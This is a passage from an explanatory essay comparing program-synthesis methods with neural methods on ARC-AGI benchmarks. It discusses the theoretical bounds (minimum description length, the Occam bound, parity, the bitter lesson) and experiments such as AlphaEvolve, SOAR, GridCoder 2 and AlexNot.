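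Ria Das, Joshua Tenenbaum, Armando Solar-Lezama and Tavares, all named on the project in Basis' *Emulating intuitive scientific discovery*, published a solution in *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (2023). Their system observes someone playing a small grid game and looks for rules that predict each frame from the previous one and the player's action. When the same frame and action have led to different results, it adds a hidden variable and works out which events change it. In the lamp example, it would add a variable for whether the player has pressed the key. The system recovered 27 of the 30 programs in the researchers' own test set and 21 of 27 in an outside collection of games.

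This method uses no language model, so its success doesn't come from a large laboratory's computing power. But it depends on Autumn, a programming language that the researchers designed for this sort of game. Autumn gives the method a great deal of built-in knowledge, which would help little with a photograph or a chemical reaction.

Basis now wants to go further with a project called MARA, for Modeling, Abstraction, and Reasoning Agents. Its targets include ARC and robotics, according to a job advertisement on MisuJob, and the broader aim is to learn from about as much data and interaction as a person needs. The project has its own benchmark, AutumnBench, which contains 43 grid worlds and 129 tasks, writes Warrier, a research trainee at Basis. An agent first explores a world freely, then has to fill in missing frames, reach a goal, or notice that the rules have changed.

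*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared people with five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better, and extra computation helped the models in only some of the benchmark's worlds. At the time, this modestly supported the view that the models lacked something other than computing power. But those models are now well over a year old, and AI has since become much better at ARC-AGI-3, which poses a similar problem.

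Much of the early progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from systems that wrote programs like those Basis studies, but used a language model to write them in Python. Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. In July 2026 it scored 99.0 percent on the public games in a run that cost $400. The approach suits the benchmark because trying moves in the simulation doesn't lower the score.

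Systems that wrote such programs had mixed results. In May, a system of six cooperating agents called DreamTeam also built an executable model of each game and scored 38.1 percent at a cost of $18,000. OPINE-World, in which one agent played while another rewrote the model and looked for faults in it, scored 78.4 percent for $1,040. Differences in the underlying language models and in how each system tested its programs could explain part of this gap.

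### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025, so at least one large laboratory already runs program search at scale. An engineer gives it a starting program and another that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs it has found so far and prompts Google's Gemini models to modify them. It runs and scores each new version, keeps the promising ones and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times.

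AlphaEvolve uses a score rather than a set of examples as its specification, and the finished program solves a problem rather than modeling data. AlphaEvolve can therefore look for answers that nobody knows yet, but only where a computer can judge them quickly. It can search for a better algorithm, for example, but not for a theory that takes a year of laboratory work to test.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it sped up part of the software for training Gemini, which cut training time by 1 percent.

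In the AlphaEvolve white paper, Alexander Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed. Results got worse without the evolutionary search, and also when the system used only a small language model. Because it needs both its search method and a capable model, AlphaEvolve is a mixed case in the dispute over ideas and compute. It also uses computing power to find ideas, some of which then save computing power.

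Gemini learned by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve does not replace that process, so program synthesis is still only one component of the system. Ndea's founders made the same point about the large laboratories. AlphaEvolve also competes with small ventures, and it has far more computing power behind it than they do.

### Inherited computing power

Poetiq pays a few dollars per puzzle, but it uses models that Google and OpenAI paid to train. The price of each request may cover a small part of that expense, which is spread over many customers. A low cost per puzzle therefore shows only what someone can add once a model is trained, not that the whole system needs little computing power.

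Imbue's experiment helps separate the two contributions, because the company ran one method on three language models of very different strength. Imbue developed the method to improve its own tool for checking AI-written code, and does not present it as a route to general intelligence. The search starts with a program that returns the input grid unchanged. In each round it selects an earlier program, usually one with a high score, and gives it to a language model with the examples and a picture of the wrong cells. The model writes out the rule in English and then writes a new version of the program. A quarter of the time it combines three earlier programs instead. The search keeps a new program only if it produces a different output on at least one grid, and stops after at most 16 rounds.

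Accuracy on the examples makes up 90 percent of a program's score. Another 7 percent comes from a language model's judgement of whether the program's rule will work on the test grid. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line but one of the test grids has a yellow one, so a program that looks for red would fit all the examples but fail the test. The last 3 percent rewards simplicity, because Imbue found that among programs that fit all the examples, the simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right. This agrees with minimum description length, the principle behind Ndea's symbolic descent.

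The table shows how Imbue's and Symbolica's methods changed the scores of six models on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. "Failures removed" is the share of a model's errors that disappeared when it used the method.

| Method | Language model | Model alone | With the method | Failures removed | Cost per puzzle with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
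| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |
| Symbolica | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 49.6% | 30% | $10.40 |
| Symbolica | GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 70.3% | 36% | $5.03 |
| Symbolica | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0% | 85.3% | 30% | $6.94 |

The score for GPT-5.2 alone counts 13 missing puzzles as failures. It scored 59.8 percent on the other 107, and using that figure instead would lower the share of failures removed to 26 percent.

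Program search helped every model, but switching to a better model usually helped more. Imbue's method raised Kimi K2.5's score to 34.0 percent, the same as Gemini 3 Flash's score without it. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 61.4 percent, far below what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. Claude Opus 4.6 without Agentica scored 29 points higher than Opus 4.5 with it, at about a third of the cost, although Opus 4.6 was also allowed more reasoning.

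The difference between models may come partly from better training data or a better training method, not only from more computing power. Google doesn't publish how much computation went into either Gemini model. The table shows that these ventures depend heavily on other companies' progress, whatever caused it.

It is also unclear from the table whether program search matters less as models improve. Imbue's method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by the fewest percentage points, but that model had little room left to improve. The method removed 59 percent of Gemini's failures, compared with 25 percent of Kimi's, so by this measure the strongest model gained the most. Symbolica's figures show no clear trend.

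Tufa Labs reached a similar conclusion about where its progress came from. The Zurich company planned in 2024 to solve ARC and then work towards AGI, but its advertisement on HNHIRING (2024) listed other research topics and did not commit the company to program synthesis. Even so, in its ARC-AGI-3 system, The Duck, a small open language model writes and runs Python as it plays. The team told ARC Prize (2026) that its gains came from better base models and letting the model see images of the game. Tools the engineers built by hand made the results worse.

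Nicky Case and Nora Danger tested program search without a trained network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes their system, AlexNot, which looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It uses evolutionary search guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. AlexNot solved 13.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035 each. It solved slightly more than Kimi K2.5 did alone, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

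AlexNot is better evidence for the power of ideas than any of the higher scores in the table, because it inherits almost no computing power. Claude helped with the code and the research but plays no part in solving the puzzles. AlexNot also shows the present limits of those ideas, since it uses no neural network and leaves nearly seven in eight puzzles unsolved. The two researchers don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic methods.

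The most impressive case for program writing comes from ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games. Impossible Research then gave it a harness called Schema, in which the model identifies the objects in a game, writes the rules as a program, tests the program against every move so far and uses it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.4 percent with Schema. The researchers reran the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which helped somewhat but can't account for a gain of 82 points. The model's weights stayed the same, so the gain took no extra training compute. For a time, then, changing how the model was used raised its score on this test more than switching to any newer model on the market would have.

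That advantage lasted five months at most. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3 percent without it, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). OpenAI may have closed the gap with more computing power, new ideas or training on similar games, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

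## Theoretical arguments for and against learning by program search

Benchmark scores mix the effects of ideas, data and computing power, so it helps to examine the theoretical case for program search separately. Chollet gave much of it in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It has three premises:

- Among the programs that fit the data, the shortest will generalise best.
- A search for short programs needs very few examples, sometimes only one or two.
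- Neural networks can guide the search well enough to make it affordable.

Mathematics supports each premise under certain conditions. Most of the objections concern how often real problems meet those conditions.

### Why a short program might generalise

Minimum description length (MDL), the principle behind symbolic descent, gives the preference for short programs an exact form. Of all the models M of some data D, choose the one that minimises

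```
L(M) + L(D | M)
```

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D | M) is the length of the data encoded with its help.

Suppose the data are a row of 1,000 cells in which red and blue alternate, except in ten places. Listing every cell takes 1,000 bits. A rule for alternating colours might take 20 bits, and recording the number and positions of the exceptions would take about 88 more, for a total of 108. A program that also accounted for all ten exceptions would be the better model only if it took fewer than 108 bits. If it needed 300, it would probably be describing accidents that won't recur in the next row.

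The formula doesn't require the model to be symbolic code. Chollet uses MDL to explain grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and, after much more training, begins to get new ones right. He also agreed with his host, Dwarkesh Patel, that language models generalise to some extent because they have to compress what they learn. His case against them needs the further claim, which doesn't follow from MDL, that a neural network, being a smooth curve, can only generalise to situations close to its training data.

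Ndea's aim of finding the shortest model also can't be achieved in general. Some programs run forever, and no method can always tell which ones, so a search can't always rule out a shorter program that works. In practice, a search runs for a limited time and returns the best program it has found. *MADIL* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which uses MDL to look for programs that solve ARC puzzles.

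### How many examples a short program needs

A result known as the Occam bound connects a program's length to the number of examples. If a program of L bits fits n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

```
(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n
```

The proof starts with a program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. Its probability of getting all n examples right is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). There are at most 2^L programs of L bits, so the probability that any such program gets all n examples right is at most 2^L × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with a small extra term for programs whose length is not known in advance.

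Learning a 100-bit program with 95 percent confidence that its error is at most 10 percent takes about 723 examples, which is modest given that there are about 10^30 possible programs of that length. A 10-bit program takes about 100 examples. Doubling the program's length squares the number of candidates but less than doubles the number of examples needed.

The required numbers of examples are still much larger than the three in a typical ARC puzzle. With three examples, the bound on a 10-bit program's error rate is 330 percent, which guarantees nothing. Even someone considering only one program would need 30 examples to reach the same confidence. A system that learns from three examples must therefore get most of its confidence from prior knowledge.

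ARC puzzles are easier than this worst case because each example shows a whole output grid, which a wrong program will seldom produce by luck. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate programs, and each wrong one has a one in ten chance of matching any given example. After three examples, about one wrong program should remain. If the chance of a match were one in 1,000, three examples would leave about one wrong program out of a billion candidates.

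This calculation assumes that the right program is among the candidates and that the wrong ones are usually very wrong. Researchers have to either design a language that makes both true or train a network to learn one.

The bound also holds for any 2^L programs listed in advance, including long and convoluted ones. It depends on the list being small and does not assume that simple rules are more likely to be true. Whether short programs generalise in practice depends on how many of the world's regularities can be expressed as short programs in the chosen language.

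### What gradient descent can miss

The theoretical case against gradient descent is strongest for rules such as parity. For example, a light might have 100 switches, only ten of which matter, and be on when an odd number of those ten are up. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten switches, so the rule takes 44 bits to specify, and the Occam bound requires about 335 examples for an error of 10 percent.

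Singhal and colleagues prove that a simplified form of gradient descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and uses each example once, needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √N / 2^b to get well above chance. Here N is the number of possible rules and b is the number of bits used to store each example's contribution to the gradient. For the light, √N is about four million. Ignoring constant factors, this minimum is about two million examples at one bit of precision but only about 60 at 16 bits, so at realistic precision the theorem rules out very little for a problem of this size. With 1,000 switches, of which 100 matter, √N is around 10^70, and no practical precision would make the minimum small.

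Parity is hard because a guess that includes nine of the ten right switches predicts the light no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close. A program search that improves on its best attempt so far would have the same problem, and symbolic descent may turn out to be such a search. Exhaustive search avoids this problem but may have to test trillions of rules. The quickest solution is ordinary algebra, since slightly more than 100 examples usually give enough equations to solve for the ten switches directly. Parity therefore shows that gradient descent is a bad way to learn some short rules, but it doesn't show that program search is the best alternative.

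A network trained by gradient descent can also learn to search. Patel described to Chollet the view that reinforcement learning could teach language models to search by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Chollet called this an empirical question and said he expected it to be the hard part. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained on scored chains of reasoning. Chollet counts its successor, o3, as a form of program search, so the success of these models supports his view that search matters, but it weakens the case for building a separate symbolic system for search.

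### The cost of search

Suppose a DSL has 50 operations and a computer can test a million programs per second. A guide that narrows the choice at each step to five operations makes an enormous difference:

| Program length | All programs | Time to test them | Programs with the guide | Time to test them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 1.6 × 10^10 | 4 hours | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 steps | 2.4 × 10^20 | 8 million years | 2.4 × 10^8 | 4 minutes |

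The guide slows the combinatorial explosion but doesn't stop it. Finding a 24-step program would still take about 1,900 years. The guide must also include the right operation among its five at every step. If it did so 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, it would keep the correct 12-step program in only 54 percent of cases. A guide that ranks operations without discarding any can't exclude the correct program, but the search may take too long to reach it.

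Singhal and colleagues measure a guide by the probability, p, that it proposes a good program on any one try. The search then takes roughly 1/p tries, however many programs the language allows. If p is one in 1,000, about 3,000 tries give a 95 percent chance of success.

A guide can also reduce the number of examples needed. Under MDL, a program with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so likelier programs get shorter codes. Choosing 12 operations from a set of 50 takes 68 bits, but only 28 if the guide narrows each choice to five. This lowers the Occam bound for an error of 10 percent from about 500 examples to 223.

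This saving is guaranteed only if the guide's probabilities don't depend on the examples used to test the program. Ndea's guide would look at a puzzle's examples before ranking the candidates, so it could favour programs that fit them by accident. Singhal and colleagues avoid this problem by showing a language model 100 of their 200 examples and using the other 100 to choose among its programs. An ARC puzzle with three examples has very few to hold back for that choice.

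Chollet has also suggested guiding the search with a second network, which could evaluate an unfinished program and signal when to go back and try something else. Knoop and Chollet propose a network that places grids on a kind of map. The system would draw a line from the input grid to the output grid, and the grids near the line would suggest the intermediate steps. This would work only if grids that are a few operations apart were also close together on the map, which is difficult to arrange when a single operation can change every cell.

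A learned library shortens programs, as `tip` did in the grid puzzles. Suppose it adds ten operations that each replace three basic ones, and four of them in a row solve the 12-step problem. The enlarged language has only 13 million four-step programs, so even an unguided search takes 13 seconds. A guide that leaves five choices per step reduces the number of programs to test to 625. But a library that stored all 125,000 possible three-step combinations would bring the number of four-step programs back to 2.4 × 10^20.

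Short programs can also be impossible to find in practice. Singhal and colleagues tested whether various methods could learn to predict a label computed with SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Its code is short, but every method they tried stayed near chance. In another task, GPT-5 with tools found an exact test for whether a 100-digit number is prime. When the researchers added 47 to each number before labelling it, accuracy fell to 80.6 percent. The addition makes the program only slightly longer but much less familiar, and a guide trained on human code is likely to depend on familiarity.

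### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton argues that over 70 years, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first but then held the systems back, until general methods with more computing power overtook them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

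A hand-made DSL looks like another case of researchers building in their own knowledge. Sutton even names space, objects and symmetries among the ideas they should stop trying to build in, and these are close to the core knowledge that ARC depends on. A language designed around them may do well on ARC but be of little use elsewhere.

But Sutton also says that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A system that learned its own operations and used more computing power to search for longer programs would follow his advice. He wants researchers to build in only the methods for discovering things, which is compatible with Chollet's guess that the code for AGI could be short. According to Summify, Chollet recommends approaches that can improve without constant work by human engineers. Knoop also accepts the lesson, and argues in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas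 Needed for AGI* that the search for new AI architectures is the one part of the field that hasn't yet benefited from scaling.

Chollet agrees with Sutton about the past 70 years but has doubted that the lesson will hold for the next 70. He argues that once computing power is plentiful, data becomes the scarce resource and efficient learning matters more. This argument is stronger in fields such as drug design, where new data may require a slow experiment, than in fields where a laboratory can use computing power to make its own data, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects some have done with grid puzzles.

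Chess offers some support for guided search. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how the chess program Stockfish could examine billions of positions but judged each one by hand-written rules. Its developers replaced those rules with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the one in its rival Leela, and Stockfish then beat Leela decisively. A small network was enough because Stockfish relied heavily on search. The search still used a lot of computation, however, and chess has known rules and a fixed set of legal moves, whereas a program synthesiser may also have to invent the moves.

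Language models may not be a pure example of the lesson either. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". If so, the lesson could eventually count against them too. A successor that learned from its own experience might need new ideas, but on Sutton's account it would outperform them by making better use of computing power.

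### Noisy data and tasks with no exact rule

The Occam bound above assumes that a program fits every example. When some of the data are wrong, even the right program will miss a few, and a different bound applies. The error on new cases is then at most the error on the examples plus

```
√( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )
```

A 100-bit program needs about 3,600 examples, five times as many as before, to bring this extra term down to ten percentage points. Noise makes program search harder but not impossible, because MDL can record a few bad data points as exceptions, like the ten odd cells in the row of 1,000. Case and Danger report that a version of their symbolic system rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements.

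Photographs are harder, since a program that works on raw pixels has to cope with variation in nearly all of them. Knoop and Chollet propose using a neural network to turn the picture into discrete objects, which the program then works on. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys methods that combine symbolic operations with neural components in this way, using both symbolic search and gradient descent. The neural part may still need a lot of training data, and its mistakes carry over into the program. If it identifies each object correctly 99 percent of the time, it will identify every object correctly in only 82 percent of scenes with 20 objects.

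Some tasks may have no short rule. No one has written a brief, exact definition of a sad face or a good translation. If the shortest adequate program took ten million bits, the Occam bound would require about 69 million examples for an error of 10 percent, and the theory would no longer imply that a few examples are enough. Singhal and colleagues tried program search on five ordinary datasets, including one for predicting people's income, and found no clear advantage. Program search came first on one dataset and was close to standard methods on the other four.

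Sutton holds that most of the world is like this. His "big world hypothesis", which he discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Chollet's proposed system would allow for approximation by keeping neural networks in its library alongside exact algorithms. That's a sensible design, but on tasks that are mostly approximation, the system would lose much of the data efficiency that is the main reason to prefer it. Whether Ndea can speed up science, as it hopes to, probably depends on the field, because the behaviour of a cell may not reduce to a one-line formula the way a law of physics can.

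### Dependence on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the five-operation language from the earlier grid puzzle, `turn` followed by `drop` takes less than five bits. In Python, the same rule might take 100 characters, or 700 bits, which would raise the Occam bound for an error of 10 percent from about 62 examples to almost 4,900.

A standard theorem limits this problem for general-purpose languages. The shortest program in one language can be longer than the shortest equivalent in another by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. This difference is negligible for a vast dataset but matters a great deal for three small grids, because the translator may be far longer than any program that would solve the puzzle.

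The best reply is that a system can learn its language and count the bits needed to define it. Suppose a set of new operations takes 10,000 bits to define and saves 695 bits on each puzzle, as in the comparison with Python. After 15 puzzles, the operations have saved more bits than their definitions required. MDL can therefore be a principled way to decide what a library should keep, if later puzzles resemble the earlier ones.

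One reason Macfarlane and colleagues give for having a neural network invent the language, as NLI does, is that designing DSLs is laborious. This approach saves human effort but requires more data and computing power.

### The computing power that search consumes

More computing power lets a search reach longer programs, and the gain is larger when a better guide leaves fewer choices at each step. A hundredfold increase in computation adds only about one step when there are 50 choices, about three when there are five, and almost seven when there are two.

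Search can also bring diminishing returns. In December 2024, Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8 percent on the first ARC-AGI with its lower computing budget and 91.5 percent with about 172 times as much. The extra computation halved the failure rate, but each doubling raised the score by an average of little more than one percentage point.

Singhal and colleagues tested at most five programs per task, but like Poetiq they relied on the computing power used to train their language models. Even if Ndea succeeded, the dispute over ideas and compute would therefore remain unsettled unless the company disclosed how much computation it used to train the guide, build the library and run the search.

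## Experiments that compare program search with neural methods

To compare program search fairly with a neural method, researchers would have to give both the same training data, computing power and built-in knowledge. They rarely manage all three, but several experiments hold enough constant to show what one part of a system contributes.

### What search adds to a trained network

Ndea's planned cycle of solving problems and growing a library closely resembles DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues built to learn a programming language and a guide for searching it at the same time. As *DreamCoder* (2020) explains, the system alternates between three phases:

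1. While "awake", it tries to solve a set of tasks, and a neural network suggests which pieces of program to use.
2. In one "sleep" phase, it looks through its solutions for code worth reusing and adds that code to the language.
3. In the other sleep phase, it trains the network on "fantasies", which are tasks it makes up by writing a random program in its current language and running it.

The fantasies give the network unlimited training examples with known answers. With the operations from the earlier grid puzzle, DreamCoder might pick `flip` and `swap` at random, run them on a few grids and train the network to recover the two operations from the results. These examples are more useful when the library contains the right operations, because random programs then look more like real solutions.

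Ellis and colleagues applied DreamCoder to eight domains. A neural network that guides program search, trained on random combinations of known program components, should also help find combinations that were not in its training data. Ordinary ARC-AGI scores are poor evidence of this, because a network may have been trained on very similar puzzles.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, Ouellette (2025) controlled exactly what each system learned from. The training set had 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid, moving its cells one column to the right or turning them green, along with some combinations. Seven test tasks combined the same operations in new ways. One was to flip the grid left to right, shift it to the right and then flip it top to bottom. Each system had three minutes per puzzle on the same type of machine.

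Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, uses execution-guided program synthesis. It writes one instruction, runs it and passes the result back to the network before choosing the next. In the earlier puzzle that needed `turn` and then `drop`, the network would receive the turned grid after the first step and only have to recognise that the coloured cells should fall. GridCoder 2 keeps its unfinished programs in a queue ordered by probability, so it can go back to an earlier alternative when the current one fails.

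| System | Method | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | Search that passes each intermediate result to the network | 80% |
| GridCoder | Search without intermediate results, in a different DSL | 43% |
| AlphaEvolve (open-source version) | GPT-4.1 mini revises Python programs | 14% |
| Omni-ARC, without pre-training | Test-time training, then direct prediction of the grid | 10% |
| GridCoder 2's network alone | Takes the likeliest instruction at each step | 10% |

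GridCoder 2 and its own network without search make the cleanest comparison because both use the same weights and DSL. Search therefore accounts for the whole rise from 10 to 80 percent. Macfarlane and colleagues found a similar increase when they added search to NLI.

The comparison with test-time training is harder to interpret. Omni-ARC, which came second in the 2024 ARC-AGI contest, normally starts from a pre-trained language model. Ouellette discarded the pre-training so that both systems would learn from the same tasks. Omni-ARC had an advantage in training data, with 800,000 pairs of grids to GridCoder 2's 200,000. But GridCoder 2 started with 34 operations that Ouellette had chosen for grid puzzles. Those operations would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

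In a second experiment, Ouellette restored Omni-ARC's pre-trained weights and its usual training on rotated and mirrored copies of puzzles. It then solved 90 percent, more than GridCoder 2. Without test-time training the score fell to 50 percent, and with the copies but no pre-training it was 36 percent. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly brings out what a network has already learned. For instance, mirroring a "shift right" puzzle produces a "shift left" puzzle, so the copies taught Omni-ARC a task that was supposed to be new. The two experiments suggest that search can replace a lot of training data, and that enough pre-training can replace search on tasks this simple.

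Even after Ouellette added 11 operations to GridCoder 2's language, the language could express solutions to at most 18 of the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, largely because it had no way to pick out objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them, or 1.5 percent of the whole training set.

Some of its solutions were also shorter than the ones Ouellette had written. In one puzzle it shifted the cells to the right but skipped the instruction to clear the left column, which was already empty. Ouellette presents this as a more efficient solution, which is true for that grid, but the shortened program would give a wrong answer if the column had coloured cells. A search that checks only a few examples can therefore accept a program that works on those examples but doesn't implement the general rule.

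### Learning from failed searches

DreamCoder trains its guide on random programs. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer tested whether a language model could improve by training on its own attempts, including the failures (*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, 2025). Their system, SOAR, has the model write 3,000 Python programs for each puzzle in the first ARC-AGI, then make 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones, using the errors as feedback.

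Most of these programs are wrong, but each one correctly solves some other puzzle. For example, if the task was to mirror a grid and the program turned it upside down, SOAR replaces the expected outputs with the upside-down grids and adds the new puzzle and its program to the training data. It selects up to 50 such pairs per puzzle, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate for variety. It also trains the model on repairs that worked. It then searches again with the improved model.

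Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds on the 400 training puzzles and two more on the 400 public test puzzles, without using the test answers. These are the shares of test puzzles solved:

| Language model | One program | Search, model unchanged | Search after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
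| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

When the researchers pooled the programs from all five models, 30,000 per puzzle, and chose each answer by a vote over the programs' outputs, the score rose to 52 percent.

Without further training, going from 32 to 123 billion weights added only one percentage point, and the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Training on past attempts raised the limit for every model. Pourcel and colleagues also compared one round of SOAR with a search that used the same total computation but never trained the model. SOAR did far better, although training took only about 5 percent of the computation. This is good evidence that changing the method can beat roughly doubling the computing power, but a hundredfold increase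 or a much better base model might have given a different result.

The smaller models also learned from programs that larger models had written, which accounted for much of the 7-billion-weight model's improvement. Before the two rounds on test puzzles, that model solved 19.9 percent after training on attempts by a model of its own size, and 33.0 percent after training on a selection of attempts by all five models over all the rounds.

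Relabelling failures helped less than training on correct programs. On the training puzzles, the 14-billion-weight model solved 29.3 percent with 3,000 programs per puzzle. Training it only on correct programs raised this to 34.7 percent, and adding relabelled failures raised it to 36.5 percent. Improvement slowed over successive rounds. Pourcel and colleagues suspect that the programs were becoming too similar, at least on the puzzles SOAR had already solved.

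### How the problem is written down

In *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*, Hocquette and Cropper (2024) tested their idea of breaking each example into small facts. They used the same search method on two forms of each problem, one with whole grids, strings or lists and the other with separate facts about each cell, letter or item. The search method was Popper, a general-purpose system that learns logical rules, running on a single processor core with no neural network or pre-training.

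Representing a list as separate facts could make a program easier to find. For example, to insert an item at the third place in a list, a program that processes the whole list needs a chain of at least eight operations. With separate facts, three short rules are enough: earlier items stay where they are, the new item goes in third place, and later items move along by one. Popper can look for each rule separately. If there were ten choices at every point, it would have to consider 100 million eight-step chains, but only 3,000 candidates for three rules of three parts each.

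The table compares the best of three whole-example representations with the version that uses separate facts, by the percentage of test answers that were correct:

| Tasks | Whole examples, 60 minutes | Separate facts, 1 minute | Separate facts, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 0% | 59% | 69% |
| ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| Text | 79% | 54% | 71% |
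| Lists | 14% | 27% | 52% |

On three of the four sets, one minute of search with the better representation beat an hour with the worse one. Text was the exception because one of the whole-example representations was designed for it. Searching for longer still helped, especially on lists. Popper also failed on puzzles that its simple vocabulary didn't suit. For example, it couldn't fill a grid with its most common colour because Hocquette and Cropper had given it no way to count.

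The researchers supplied the better idea here, and Popper only had to use it. For Ndea's plan to work, a system would have to find good ways of describing problems by itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether Popper learns better than a neural network. Hocquette and Cropper say direct comparisons with language models are difficult because the models' pre-training data may include the test puzzles. They note that the ARChitects, a team that won an ARC-AGI contest with a neural system, trained it on 531,318 examples, whereas Popper used only the two to ten examples in each task.

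Language models can also write rules in English, as in Jeremy Berman's system from September 2025. His earlier system evolved Python functions, but he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that context-dependent rules in ARC-AGI-2 turned into long, fragile code. Eric Pang's system kept Python and took the idea of a growing library from DreamCoder.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) gives both systems' results on the first version of the benchmark. The costs per puzzle for ARC-AGI-2 are the totals on ARC Prize's leaderboard divided by 120, the number of puzzles.

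| System | Form of the rules | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | English instructions | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| Pang | Python with a growing library | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |

Berman's lead on ARC-AGI-2 is about four puzzles, which could easily be chance. The difference in cost is too large to be chance, since his system cost more than three times as much as Pang's on ARC-AGI-1 and almost eight times as much on ARC-AGI-2. Pang's library may be the reason, but his search could also have been cheaper in other ways, and neither developer tested the other's representation in his own system. Berman's two systems don't isolate the effect of English either, because the language model changed along with the form of the rules. The first scored 53.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second scored 79.6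 percent with Grok 4. Imbue ran a cleaner test by using both forms in one system, and found no significant gain in accuracy from English alone.

Moghe and Chin combined the two forms using a single language model, DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off. Several copies each describe a puzzle's pattern in English, and another copy turns the descriptions into a Python program and tests it on the examples. With one attempt to write a program, the model solved 15.5 percent of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With this arrangement, it solved 57.5 percent at $0.25 a puzzle. Generating new descriptions when a program failed raised the score to 67.3 percent and the cost to $0.62 a puzzle.

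The researchers then removed parts of the cheaper version. Removing the feedback from failed examples, which helped the system correct its code, lowered its score by less than one percentage point, while removing the scratchpad it used to work through the problem before writing code lowered it by almost six. The system benefited more from thinking about what the rule might be than from repairing programs, which is rather different from what Pourcel and colleagues found with weaker models. Since the model's reasoning was switched off, some of the gain from the scratchpad may have come from restoring an ability the model already had.

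### Search on a very small budget

All of these systems except Popper and GridCoder 2 rely on language models trained by large companies. AlexNot, a purely symbolic system by Case and Danger, is a stricter test of how far search can go alone. It scores candidate programs on their errors and complexity, changes the better ones and repeats. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search in place of a trained model. AlexNot also keeps many plausible programs at once, so it can return several answers weighted by how likely they are.

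It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 13.33 percent. Running the whole set took about an hour on one processor core and cost less than half a cent.

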